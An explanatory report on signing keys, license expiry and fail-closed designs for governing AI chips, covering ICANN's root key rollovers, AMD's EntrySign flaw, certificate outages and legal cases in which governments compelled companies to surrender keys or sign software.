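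ICANN planned the first change for October 2017 but postponed it for a year. Some resolvers report which root keys they trust, and 6–8% of those trusted only the old key. Huston writes that this share later rose to 20%, fell to 5% shortly before the change, and was 7% on the day of the change, October 11, 2018.

The damage was much smaller than these figures suggested. Huston measured it with online advertisements, which couldn't load for users whose resolvers had failed. In 35 networks, the number of users behind signature-checking resolvers fell by at least a third. Three of those networks appear to have turned off signature checking, and they hadn't turned it back on by October 17. Huston estimated that the key change affected 0.2–0.3% of internet users, though he couldn't confirm that it had caused every drop. Its planners had recommended reversing it if it affected 0.5%. ICANN had heard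 of only two internet providers with outages. Chipmakers that relied on complaints to find chips that had failed after a key change could miss many of them.

For the second change, ICANN gave operators more time by publishing the new key in January 2025, 21 months before it took over. According to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026), more than 95% of the resolvers sending reports had adopted it after about 500 days, almost the same pace as before. The new key began signing on October 11, 2026. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, ICANN announced four days later that the change had gone as planned but that it was looking into reports of affected systems. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists April 29 as the date for deleting its private half.

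At 95% adoption, the fleet of 2 million chips in the earlier example would still include 100,000 that hadn't updated. The last few percent can take a very long time to update. Wessels and Arends found that 3.5% of reporting DNS resolvers still had the key that ICANN revoked in 2019. Keeping a revoked key does little harm if nobody has the private key, but if a firmware key were stolen, smugglers would want the chips that still accepted it.

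Unlike resolvers, chips with spare slots already have the new key's hash. But the chipmaker has to generate every spare key before the first chip ships and keep it safe until the last chip retires. ICANN can generate a new root key when it needs one. It generated a replacement in 2023 but retired it before use because the HSMs protecting it were reaching the end of their supported life. A chipmaker in that position would have to move its spare keys to new HSMs, since it couldn't add a new key's hash to chips it had already sold.

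### How AMD repaired a broken signature check

Revocation also depends on the chip checking signatures correctly. In 2025, Google researchers disclosed EntrySign, a flaw in how AMD processors check microcode signatures. AMD had hashed data with CMAC, a function meant for parties who share a secret key, but had used an example key from a NIST publication. Anyone who knows a CMAC key can construct different data with the same result, so the researchers could make a false signing key match the value stored in the processor. Revoking AMD's real key wouldn't have helped, and neither would switching to a spare that went through the same check.

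AMD couldn't rewrite the check built into processors it had already sold, so it released a microcode update that replaces the checking routine with one that uses a secure hash function. Microcode updates disappear when the power goes off, so the computer has to load the repair each time it starts. AMD also updated the firmware of its security processor to make sure the repair loads before the main processor cores can install anything forged. The owner usually gets the repair through new startup firmware from the computer's manufacturer.

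The flaw is still in the hardware, so the repair has to load at every start. Exploiting EntrySign required administrator access, which a chip's owner normally has. An owner who wanted to remove a chip's restrictions would also have a reason to avoid the repair or go back to older startup firmware. On an AI chip, a regulator would need rollback protection and an attestation report to confirm that the repair was in place.

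### When the algorithm itself fails

Forging a signature normally requires the private key or access to a machine that can use it. If someone breaks the signature algorithm, they may need only the public key, which they can get from any firmware release that includes it. HSMs and background checks don't protect against this, and neither does a 5-of-5 quorum if all five holders use the broken algorithm.

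Unused slots offer some protection because the fuses contain only hashes of the public keys. If the chipmaker has never published K2's public key, an attacker can't start breaking K2 until the first release signed with it comes out. The chipmaker then has to get that release onto chips before the attacker breaks K2. This could work if breaking a key takes months, but not if it takes an hour.

AI models have begun to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. HAWK, a candidate for a US post-quantum signature standard, had withstood two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found a much better attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The attack cut the expected work to recover a private key for the small HAWK-256 version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67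 million. Larger HAWK keys are still impractical to attack. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. No products used HAWK, so nobody had to replace any keys.

*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that this attack was easy to check because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered keys. Other results take longer to check. The same model needed about a week to find a faster attack on the AES cipher reduced to 7 of its 10 rounds, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to gain confidence in it. A chipmaker might have to decide whether to burn fuses before experts agree that an attack works.

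Some smaller RSA keys have also been broken. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports the factoring of an 896-bit challenge number. But Nvidia's firmware keys are about 3,000 bits long, and factoring a 3,072-bit number would take roughly 10^17 times as much work, according to the usual formula for the number field sieve, the best published method for ordinary computers. The result doesn't threaten those keys unless someone finds a much better method.

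### Which schemes the December findings affect

Anthropic and OpenAI didn't name the schemes affected by the weaknesses they announced on December 5, 2026. They say the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent work on the mathematics behind ML-DSA. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

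The main public clue is an NSA advisory from December 2. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, quotes its advice to look for algorithms missing from the agency's current and previous approved lists. The advisory's examples include EdDSA (the family that contains Ed25519) and elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and that RSA and P-384 might be acceptable for now.

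Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the advisory would probably have listed them even without a new attack. Garrett also notes that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm from each family. The wording alone seems to justify Hurst's caution, but a chip designer choosing a permanent key has little reason to rely on a 256-bit curve.

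Sources also disagree about whether the discovery affects RSA. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites the Financial Times for the claim that it doesn't. But *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who says the company was briefed, warned about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography".

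| Scheme | Relevance to chip signing | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, about 3,000 bits | Nvidia's GPU firmware | No public break; reportedly unaffected by the new findings |
| Ed25519 and other 256-bit curves | FROST and transparency-log witnesses | Not officially named; Valsorda suspects a serious weakness |
| P-384 | Caliptra's elliptic-curve signatures | No public break; on the NSA's earlier approved list |
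| ML-DSA | Post-quantum firmware signatures | Unaffected, according to Anthropic and OpenAI |
| LMS and XMSS | Post-quantum firmware signatures | No reported break; security depends on a hash function |
| HAWK | None | Weakened and withdrawn |

A large enough quantum computer would break the first three rows whatever the new findings turn out to be.

### Replacing an algorithm on a chip

Replacing a signature algorithm is harder than replacing a key, because the boot ROM must already be able to check the new algorithm's signatures. No update can add ML-DSA to a ROM that can check only RSA. Firmware that loads later could use ML-DSA to check the code that follows it, but an attacker who could forge RSA signatures would replace that firmware first. A post-quantum public key can be much larger than an elliptic-curve key, but it needs no more fuse space, because the fuses store only its SHA-384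 hash, which is still 384 bits.

New chips can avoid this by requiring signatures from two unrelated algorithms, as Caliptra does. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the agency's urgency because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. Their newness is a good reason not to rely on only one of them. A chip could require both ML-DSA, which is based on lattice mathematics, and LMS, which is based on a hash function. If one failed, the other would still prevent forgeries, though the chip would then depend on a single algorithm.

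A ROM that supports both algorithms could also let the chipmaker retire one by burning a fuse. The steps would follow the same order as for a stolen key, and burning the fuse shouldn't leave the chip without an algorithm it can use.

Chips that can check only RSA at startup don't have this option. If someone breaks RSA at the key size Nvidia uses, the owner of such a chip could forge firmware for it, and a signed update couldn't permanently prevent this. A regulator would then have to rely on inspections or replace the chip.

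## What happens when no valid signature arrives

A theft produces signatures that chips should reject. The opposite problem is silence, when a license or update expires and no valid replacement arrives. The designer has to decide in advance what the chip will do then, and there are four basic choices:

- A fail-closed chip stops.
- A fail-open chip keeps working under the last rules it installed.
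- A chip with reduced operation slows down or does only certain tasks.
- A chip with a grace period runs normally for a fixed time, then does one of the other three.

### Five causes of silence

The chip has no way to detect why a signature is missing, so the designer can't choose a different response for each cause. The same default has to cover all of these:

| Cause | Fail-closed | Fail-open | Reduced operation | Grace period |
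|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost key | Chips stop for good; competitors gain | Rules can never change; owners gain | Chips stay limited for good | Only delays the loss |
| Dead signing service | Chips stop until the repair; rivals gain | Work continues; owners gain | Some work continues | Enough if the repair is quick |
| Political deadlock | Whoever holds out gains | Supporters of the old rules gain | The holdout's threat is weaker | Negotiators get a deadline |
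| Deliberate refusal | The signer gains | The barred owner gains | The owner keeps minor uses | The owner gains time |
| Cut-off data center | Whoever cut the link gains | The owner gains, and may cut the link itself | Some work continues | Staff can deliver licenses by hand |

Licensing hardly restrains chip owners if it fails open, meaning that the chip keeps running without a valid license. An owner who expected a refusal could unplug the network cable. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, point out that an owner can block any "stop" message, so an expiring license is the only reliable remote off-switch. Fail-open works better for voluntary rules. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), optional updates are sufficient if the chip only has to prove which rules it follows, because the proof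 would reveal a skipped update.

A lost key does the most damage in a fail-closed design, but a spare key slot would make the loss temporary rather than permanent. For a data center that is cut off, Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. A data diode, which passes data in only one direction, could also bring licenses into an isolated site. That would work for licenses tied to a chip's fixed ID, but not for Petrie's off-switch, because each security block must first send out a new random number.

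### Updates that expire after three months

The most detailed plan for when no valid signature arrives is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which puts an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks and enforces rules. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that each update specify its own lifetime, for example three months. If the owner hasn't installed a new update by then, the device locks down. The first versions might last only a month, so that developers could fix bugs quickly, and later ones might last longer.

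The lifetime also determines how long an owner can ignore a new rule. If updates are due every three months, a state could put off installing a stricter rule until its rivals had installed it, and then be the only one free to break it for up to three months.

In this plan, a group of major states or blocs, called approvers, must all sign every update. If they can't agree, every device eventually locks down, so any approver can demand concessions in return for its signature. Aarne and Petrie worry particularly about an approver that has secretly freed its own chips, because it could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's. They propose letting some of the approvers extend the old rules.

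A device could fall back on a restrictive baseline ruleset that nobody can revoke, instead of locking down. Petrie and colleagues compare this ruleset to a bill of rights. It might allow any computation on a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside world, and specific AI models that authorities had approved in advance. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also considers a version that slows the chip down. The permitted speed would have to be low enough for the rules to have much effect, but not so low that the fallback is almost a shutdown.

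Aarne and Petrie call a baseline ruleset "technically very challenging" for early devices. The device has to verify the size of its cluster and the speed of its outside connection, or an owner could combine many supposedly small clusters into a large one. Security flaws in the ruleset are also hard to fix, because it is meant to work without the signer's approval and the signer therefore can't force owners to update it. An owner who found a flaw could deliberately let the normal rules expire and then exploit the flaw.

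### A 14-day outage and 100,000 chips

Suppose 100,000 chips have 90-day licenses with evenly staggered expiry dates, so about 1,111 licenses expire each day. If owners renew only at expiry, a 14-day signing outage stops about 15,600 chips.

If owners renew 30 days early, and each new license starts when the old one ends, every chip always has at least 30 days of licensed time left. The same outage then stops no chips. But if the regulator bars an owner, that owner can also keep running every chip for at least 30 more days, and the average chip stops after 75 days instead of 45.

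The regulator can shorten this delay by issuing shorter licenses with the same reserve:

| License length | Minimum reserve | Stopped by a 14-day outage | Stopped by a 45-day outage | Barred owner's last chip stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | None | 15,600 | 50,000 | Day 90 |
| 90 days | 30 days | 0 | 16,700 | Day 120 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 0 | 50,000 | Day 60 |
| 7 days | 14 days | 0 | 100,000 | Day 21 |

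Seven-day licenses with a 14-day reserve keep chips running through a two-week outage and still stop a barred owner within three weeks. If an outage outlasts the reserve, the whole fleet stops within a week. The regulator also has to sign about 14,300 licenses a day instead of 1,111.

A reserve is a license stockpile that the regulator has agreed to. Petrie lists stockpiling as an attack on the firmware design, but also recommends storing several licenses on each chip to avoid interruptions. The regulator therefore needs to limit the size of the stockpile. Proof that a chip has used its old licenses would help, but if licenses count clock cycles, an owner could secretly leave chips idle and save their allowances for later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore suggests requiring usage reports. Licenses could also expire on a set date if the chip had a secure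 clock.

### Outages from expired certificates

The right size for a reserve depends partly on how long signing failures last. Expired certificates provide some evidence, because software that rejects them often fails closed, much as an unlicensed chip would.

| Case | What expired | Scale | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| O2, December 2018 | A certificate in Ericsson's network software | 25 million direct customers | Almost 23 hours |
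| Firefox, May 2019 | A certificate behind nearly all add-ons | Millions of users | Under 9 hours to release a fix, then 6–12 to reach most users |
| Chromecast, March 2025 | A 10-year certificate authority | Two device models | 8 days, or 11 for devices that users had reset |
| Logitech, January 2026 | A five-year developer certificate | Two Mac apps | A patch within two days |

In the O2 case, Ericsson had written the certificate directly into software that the British mobile operator depended on. *O2 network outage* (2019), a report by the UK regulator Ofcom, found that nobody had warned O2 about this and that finding a fix took around 12 hours. The failure affected people in more than 11 countries, according to *Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage* (Daffron and Quantrill, 2018).

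Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, knew when its certificate would expire. *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019) says Mozilla had already generated a replacement. But staff had misunderstood which certificates Firefox checked for expiry, and Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) says the test plan didn't cover future dates.

Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains that Firefox rechecks add-ons about once a day, at a different time for each user, so Mozilla could protect some users by quickly sending a hotfix that suspended the checks. An AI chip could have a similar emergency override, but a thief who could forge the override command would no longer need licenses.

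Mozilla kept the root key offline at a secure site to protect it from theft, which also slowed the repair. An engineer had to drive to the site, and the team needed several attempts to issue the right certificate. A governance key held in vaults in several countries could take much longer to use.

An expired certificate can also block the update that would fix the problem. Logitech's Mac app stopped working after a certificate expired on January 6 (PC Gamer, *An expired certificate led to the Logitech app going down*, 2026). Users had to install the patch by hand because the in-app updater had stopped working too (Logitech, 2026). An AI chip that stops computing must therefore still be able to accept new licenses and firmware.

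Thomson (2025) traces the Chromecast failure to a certificate authority that expired on March 9. Many owners made the repair harder by resetting their devices while trying to fix them, and Google needed a separate app update to get those devices working again (Google, 2025). Some users on Google's forum reported success after setting their phones' clocks back to before the expiry date, and the owner of a barred chip would also try setting the clock back.

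The cause of a larger outage, in Microsoft's Exchange Online email service, is less certain. Microsoft confirmed the problems on August 31, 2026. Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) reproduces an error message about an expired certificate, but the Microsoft statement it quotes doesn't give a cause.

Certificates can also become invalid before they expire. In October 2026, an error in GoDaddy's documentation invalidated 403,643 certificates, and browsers began warning visitors about government websites, according to Antipov (2026), in *403 643 сертификата — в мусор*. A license signer with strict rules could similarly disable chips whose owners had done nothing wrong.

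Long notice helps when certificates are due to expire. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) gave administrators about seven months' warning that the first certificates would expire on May 17, 2027. Pogorelec's *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (2026) describes a loss of updates rather than a shutdown, so this expiry, like the Secure Boot expiry in 2026, is closer to fail-open.

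A 14-day reserve would have covered every repair in the table. But these companies still had their keys and wanted to restore service quickly. A political deadlock could easily last longer than 14 days, and if nobody can recover the key, any reserve will eventually run out.

### Always and never

Designers of nuclear weapons face a similar conflict, known as the always/never problem. A weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and never work otherwise. The United States protects many of its weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon unusable until someone enters the right code.

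These locks are fail-closed, so a crew that can't get the code can't use the weapon. For decades, American ballistic missile submarines had no such locks, partly because a submarine might lose contact with its commanders. To prepare for such a loss of contact, Britain's prime minister writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

Fail-closed without a reserve is a much worse choice for AI chips than for nuclear weapons, because a licensed chip needs permission again and again, while a weapon stays locked and may never need permission to work. If the people who hold the nuclear codes were unreachable for two weeks in peacetime, the weapons would just stay in storage. In the example above, a two-week failure could stop 15,600 working chips.

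The balance between "always" and "never" also depends on how many signatures are required. Petrie and colleagues mention accepting a license from any one of several governments, which would favor "always", or requiring all or most of them to sign, which would favor "never".

### Hospitals and other critical users

A hospital that uses AI to read scans may rent computing power in a large data center, so barring the data center's owner could also cut off the hospital. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that unplugging a data center in an emergency would also shut down any important non-AI computing there, so it advises against putting such computing in the same place as AI computing.

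Aarne and Petrie suggest treating chips for AI research differently from chips that run finished models, particularly in critical systems. Research chips would need continued approval from every approver, while chips that run finished models would have a baseline ruleset that prevented research. A hospital could keep using an approved model if the approvers deadlocked. But if the model later turned out to be dangerous, nobody could reliably withdraw a permanent approval.

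Until baseline rulesets are practical, a longer reserve for a limited number of chips seems the safer option. If 2,000 of the 100,000 chips had a 180-day reserve, a barred owner would keep 2% of its computing power for at least six months. Data centers would have a strong incentive to exaggerate how many chips their critical customers needed, so the regulator would have to check their claims. Hospitals would still need a way to work without AI, because power and networks also fail.

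### Attacks on the signing service

If chips stop working when no valid signature arrives, an attacker can disable a rival's chips by stopping the signing service from signing, without forging a license or entering a data center. Hardware security modules don't prevent this, and if four of five key holders must sign, the attacker only has to stop two of them.

A reserve makes brief attacks on the signing service pointless. If every chip holds a 30-day reserve, an attacker would have to keep the service down for more than a month before any chip stopped. Destroying the signing key and all its backups would do more lasting damage.

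A more serious weakness of Petrie's off-switch is that each block's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. An attacker who blocked the signing service and then briefly cut a data center's power would stop every chip there at once, however much time was left on the chips' licenses. The earlier firmware design would work better in this case. A chip would still lose the rest of its current license when the power went off, but Petrie would let it store unused licenses that survive the outage.

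A state that depended on a signer in a rival state would want to store a large reserve of licenses in case of a crisis, but the signer might see the extra requests as preparation to break the rules. If the signer refused, the state would have even more reason to look for a way around the license check.

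## Governments as key holders and as sources of signing orders

A government can control a signing key by holding it or by giving orders to the company that does. The United States tried direct custody with an encryption chip in the 1990s and still practices it with military satellite navigation. Governments have more often given orders to companies, and an order can demand any of three acts:

- **Handing over the key.** The government can then sign whatever it likes without asking again.
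- **Signing under orders.** The company keeps the key, so the government needs its cooperation for each release.
- **Silent refusal.** The company withholds a signature that it would otherwise have given, such as a license for a foreign data center, and doesn't explain why.

No published case involves firmware for an AI chip. Most of the keys below protected private messages, so the courts weighed privacy against policing and did not have to consider rules on chip use.

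### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the NSA had designed. It was supposed to give the public strong encryption without ending wiretaps. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how it worked. Each chip had its own permanent 80-bit "unit key". The factory split a copy of this key into two components and sent one to NIST, part of the Commerce Department, and the other to the Treasury. Either component alone revealed nothing about the key.

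At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. This contained the chip's serial number, the key for that call (encrypted with the unit key) and a 16-bit checksum. Police who intercepted the call could read the serial number and take it to both agencies with a court order. The agencies' two components together gave police the unit key, which decrypted the key for the call.

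The Escrowed Encryption Standard used 2-of-2 custody, but both agencies that held the key parts answered to the president. The split protected the keys against a thief or a corrupt official in one agency, but did little against an administration that wanted to misuse them. When the government asked for public comment, nearly all the responses from industry and individuals opposed the standard, and some objected that the government couldn't be an independent escrow agent. NIST replied in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) that the choice of escrow agents was separate from the technical standard.

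Foreign users had another reason for distrust. The NSA told the National Research Council that NSA access to the keys would be tied to "legitimate foreign intelligence targets". Those targets could not expect to be told of the surveillance afterwards, as Americans wiretapped by the police normally would be.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher, found a way to use the encryption without the escrow. Blaze (2011) explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the receiving chip could check a LEAF only by its checksum, which had 65,536 (2^16) possible values. A user could therefore try random LEAFs on their own chip until it accepted one. The other phone would accept it too, and the call would be encrypted, but police would find nothing useful in the LEAF.

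NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* correctly pointed out that the trick exposed nobody's conversations and, at 28 minutes, took too long for a phone call. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which cites Clipper as a warning against the Chip Security Act, is therefore wrong to write that the flaw allowed "unauthorized access" through the backdoor. Blaze had shown how an owner could disable the government's access, which is also the main threat to a governance rule on an AI chip. An owner would have good reason to wait 28 minutes if it freed a chip from such a rule for years. A full-length digital signature would defeat this kind of guessing, but the owner would still have the equipment that checks the signature and a reason to tamper with it.

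Clipper failed mainly for other reasons. Blaze blames the growing database of keys, which would have been an attractive target, and the cost of special hardware when software could encrypt calls almost for free. Use of the chip was also voluntary. By early 1996 AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 of its secure phones, and some models didn't contain the chip. NIST had estimated that the escrow system would cost $16 million a year to run, or more than $1,000 for each phone sold.

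The economic problem doesn't apply well to AI chips, because nobody can replace a data-center GPU with free software, but the objection to government custody applies much better.

Clipper also shows that a government may not need an order. AT&T had planned to sell a phone with ordinary encryption and no escrow. The government persuaded it to switch to Clipper and promised to buy many of the new phones, and AT&T recalled the original model.

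### Keys for military GPS

The US military broadcasts an open GPS signal for everyone and encrypted signals for its own forces and approved allies. A receiver needs a current key to use the encrypted signals, which are harder to fake. These keys don't sign anything, but they expire, so the United States can cut off a user by not renewing them, just as a license signer can by not renewing a license.

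DSCA's *LOA Note Regarding Authorized Release and Transfer of Global Positioning System (GPS/PPS)*, a memo from the Pentagon agency that manages arms sales, describes a policy that sorts allied and friendly nations into four groups. Three of the groups get access under agreements between defense ministries. Other parts of the US government also depend on the Pentagon. A procedure from NASA (2000) includes a yearly review of whether to renew expired keys for space missions. The policy behind this control, according to the White House (2021), is to protect American and allied use of GPS and keep adversaries from using it for hostile purposes.

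Space Systems Command, the part of the US Space Force that buys its equipment, has announced an agreement that lets participating allies build military receivers and share them with each other. Building a receiver doesn't give an ally the power to issue keys for it.

Allies have accepted this arrangement for decades, but their position is easier than a foreign chip buyer's. A military receiver without a current key can still use the open signal, so withholding the key reduces the receiver's performance without disabling it. The keys also give the ally an extra service, whereas a governance key would enforce limits on the buyer. Even so, the European Union built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, with a separate encrypted service for governments. Russia and China also have their own systems.

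### Lavabit and the order to surrender a key

Lavabit was a small American email service with about 400,000 users. In June 2013 the FBI got a court order to collect data about one user's messages, though not their contents. Lavabit's encryption prevented this, so the government demanded the private keys that protected every user's connections.

Just Security reports that Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, responded with an 11-page printout of the key in illegible 4-point type. According to Courthouse News, the judge held the company in contempt and fined it $5,000 a day until it supplied a usable copy. Levison handed over the keys two days after the government's new deadline and then closed the service. The court had sealed the case, so he couldn't tell his customers why.

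Lavabit used only five pairs of keys, one for each mail protocol. Anyone with a private key could read users' traffic or impersonate the company's servers, so an order about one person gave the government the technical means to spy on all of Lavabit's users. A court could forbid the FBI to do that, but Lavabit could no longer prevent it. Similarly, anyone with a copy of a firmware signing key could sign firmware for every chip that accepts that key.

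In April 2014, the appeals court upheld the contempt finding against Lavabit without deciding whether the government may demand a company's private key. Lavabit had raised only a one-sentence objection in the lower court, which wasn't enough to preserve its argument, according to Homan and Kincaid's case summary *United States v. Lavabit*.

When Lavabit's handover of its key became public in October 2013, the company that had issued its certificate treated the key as compromised and revoked the certificate. A chipmaker in Lavabit's position might be unable to tell anyone that it needed to burn a revocation fuse.

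### Apple and the order to sign

The closest precedent for a compelled firmware signature is the 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI. The FBI wanted to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it ran only system software that Apple had signed.

On February 16 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write and sign a version of its software that removed the erase function and the delays between passcode guesses. The software would contain the phone's unique identifier and run on no other device, because changing the identifier would invalidate the signature. A government could use the same method to direct a firmware update at the chips in one data center.

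The order relied on the All Writs Act, a law from 1789 that lets courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. In a 1977 case about a telephone company, the Supreme Court had considered how closely the company was connected to the investigation, how much the order would burden it, and whether the government needed its help. The government argued that Apple met these criteria because it controlled the phone's software.

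Apple replied that Congress had never given courts this power and that a 1994 wiretapping law weighed against it. It estimated that the work would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks, and warned that prosecutors would then make many similar requests. It also argued that the order violated the First Amendment because code is speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Apple, arguing that the required signature would force the company to endorse code it considered dangerous.

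In a footnote citing the Lavabit case, the government explained that it hadn't asked for Apple's source code and signing key because it thought Apple would like that even less. It added that if Apple preferred to hand them over, doing so might save Apple's programmers some work. The government evidently saw the two demands as alternatives.

In a Brooklyn case, another magistrate judge had refused to order Apple to unlock a phone. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes the judge's view that the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer". Apple could already bypass the older software on that phone, so the judge rejected a less demanding request than the one in California.

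No appeals court ruled on either case. The FBI found another way into the California phone and withdrew its request in March 2016, and the government dropped the Brooklyn case after someone supplied the passcode. Both disputes were public, but courts can also seal such orders.

### The British notices to Apple

The British government can give a company a technical capability notice, an order to build or keep the ability to help with surveillance. The campaign group Liberty (2026) describes these notices as orders to change a service so that the state can use its investigatory powers. The company needs permission even to reveal that a notice exists.

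One such notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional Apple feature that keeps encryption keys on users' devices so that Apple can't read their stored data. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain in February 2025 and challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for surveillance cases. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2025) refused the government's request to keep even the existence of the case secret.

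In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand on Apple. The Financial Times reported that the British government issued another order in September. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* records that the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and that the new order reportedly applied only to "British users". Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption* questions whether Apple could distinguish those users from, for example, Americans living in Britain.

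Apple brought a new claim in July 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the tribunal ruled on November 19 that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". The judges found that confirming the notice gave adversaries no information they couldn't find elsewhere. They haven't decided whether the notice is lawful, and plan to hear that question in the first half of 2027. The notice had officially been secret for almost two years, although newspapers had reported on it from the start.

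The secrecy extended to Apple's home country. Two members of Congress wrote, in a letter quoted in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment (2026), that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the US vice president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

The British government says it never has direct access to a company's systems, so this is not a demand for a key like the one Lavabit received. But if Apple had to change its software to comply, it would have to sign the change. The law covers postal and telecommunications operators. Britain defines telecommunications operators broadly, but a company that only makes chips isn't an obvious target.

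### Australia, Russia and China

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 comes closer to covering chipmakers, because it applies to companies that make components for communications equipment or supply software for it. Officials can order a company to use an ability it already has, or to build a new one. The listed forms of help include installing software and removing electronic protection. The act forbids orders that would create a "systemic weakness" or stop a company from fixing one, but it allows a weakness aimed at a particular person's devices. An order for a master signing key would probably break that rule, while an order to sign an update for one suspect's device might not. Disclosing an order without permission can bring five years in prison.

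On July 12, 2017, Russia's security service, the FSB, ordered the messaging company Telegram to provide the "data relating to the [encryption] keys" of six users suspected of terrorism. It gave the company a week and asked for the material by email. Telegram replied that the six used end-to-end encryption, so it couldn't comply without weakening the protection of all its users. A court fined the company that December, and in April 2018 another ordered the app blocked, but it stayed available in Russia.

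A Telegram user challenged Russia's requirement to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages at the European Court of Human Rights. In *Case of Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the court held that the requirement was disproportionate because it risked forcing companies to weaken encryption for everyone. Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022, so the ruling matters more as a precedent for other European countries. The ruling protects private correspondence, so a data center objecting to a limit on its computing power would need a different argument.

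Russian law also required companies to install equipment that gave the FSB remote access. In the same judgment, the European Court of Human Rights said that requiring officials to show the company their authorization before getting access is an important safeguard, and found a system without this step "particularly prone to abuse". A government with its own copy of a signing key could also skip this step. If a separate organization holds the key, someone outside the government at least sees each request.

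China's laws are broader and vaguer. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep it secret. The Counterterrorism Law requires telecommunications and internet companies to provide decryption and other technical help, and the Cybersecurity Law imposes a similar duty on network operators. None of these provisions mentions firmware signatures. In 2018 the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun gave Huawei an opinion that the laws didn't authorize the government to order backdoors in Huawei's equipment. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, disagreed, replying that the wording mattered less than the fact that companies had no practical way to refuse. Clarke's view seems the better guide for a foreign buyer, who would have to rely on a company's ability to resist an order it couldn't disclose.

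| Case or law | Handing over a key | Signing under orders | Refusing to sign | Could it be secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | Government had copies from the start | Not involved | Not involved | Yes, at least until a wiretap ended |
| Military GPS | Government issues the keys | Not involved | Equivalent to not renewing a key | A refusal could be |
| Lavabit | Yes | Not involved | Not involved | Yes, the court sealed it |
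| Apple and the FBI | Suggested as an alternative | Yes | Not involved | Yes, though this order was public |
| UK notices | Contents not public | Possible, if Apple must change software | Contents not public | Yes |
| Australia's act | Probably barred for a master key | Possible for one target | Can't block a fix for a systemic weakness | Yes |
| Russia and Telegram | Yes | Not demanded | Not demanded | This demand became public |
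| Chinese laws | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Yes |

### US powers over a chipmaker's signature

The main American chipmakers are under US jurisdiction, so the US government's powers matter most. The broadest power it might use to order a signature is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The president can put government orders ahead of other customers', require companies to accept contracts, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities". When Rozenshtein analyzed the act in February 2026, its latest extension ran only through September, so an order under it now would depend on a further renewal.

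The analysis concerned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat to use the DPA against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its AI model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Some federal agencies think the act can make a company accept contracts for products it doesn't normally supply. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that Congress would have had to say so clearly. Charlie Bullock, who has also studied how the act applies to AI, thought neither side's case was "a slam dunk".

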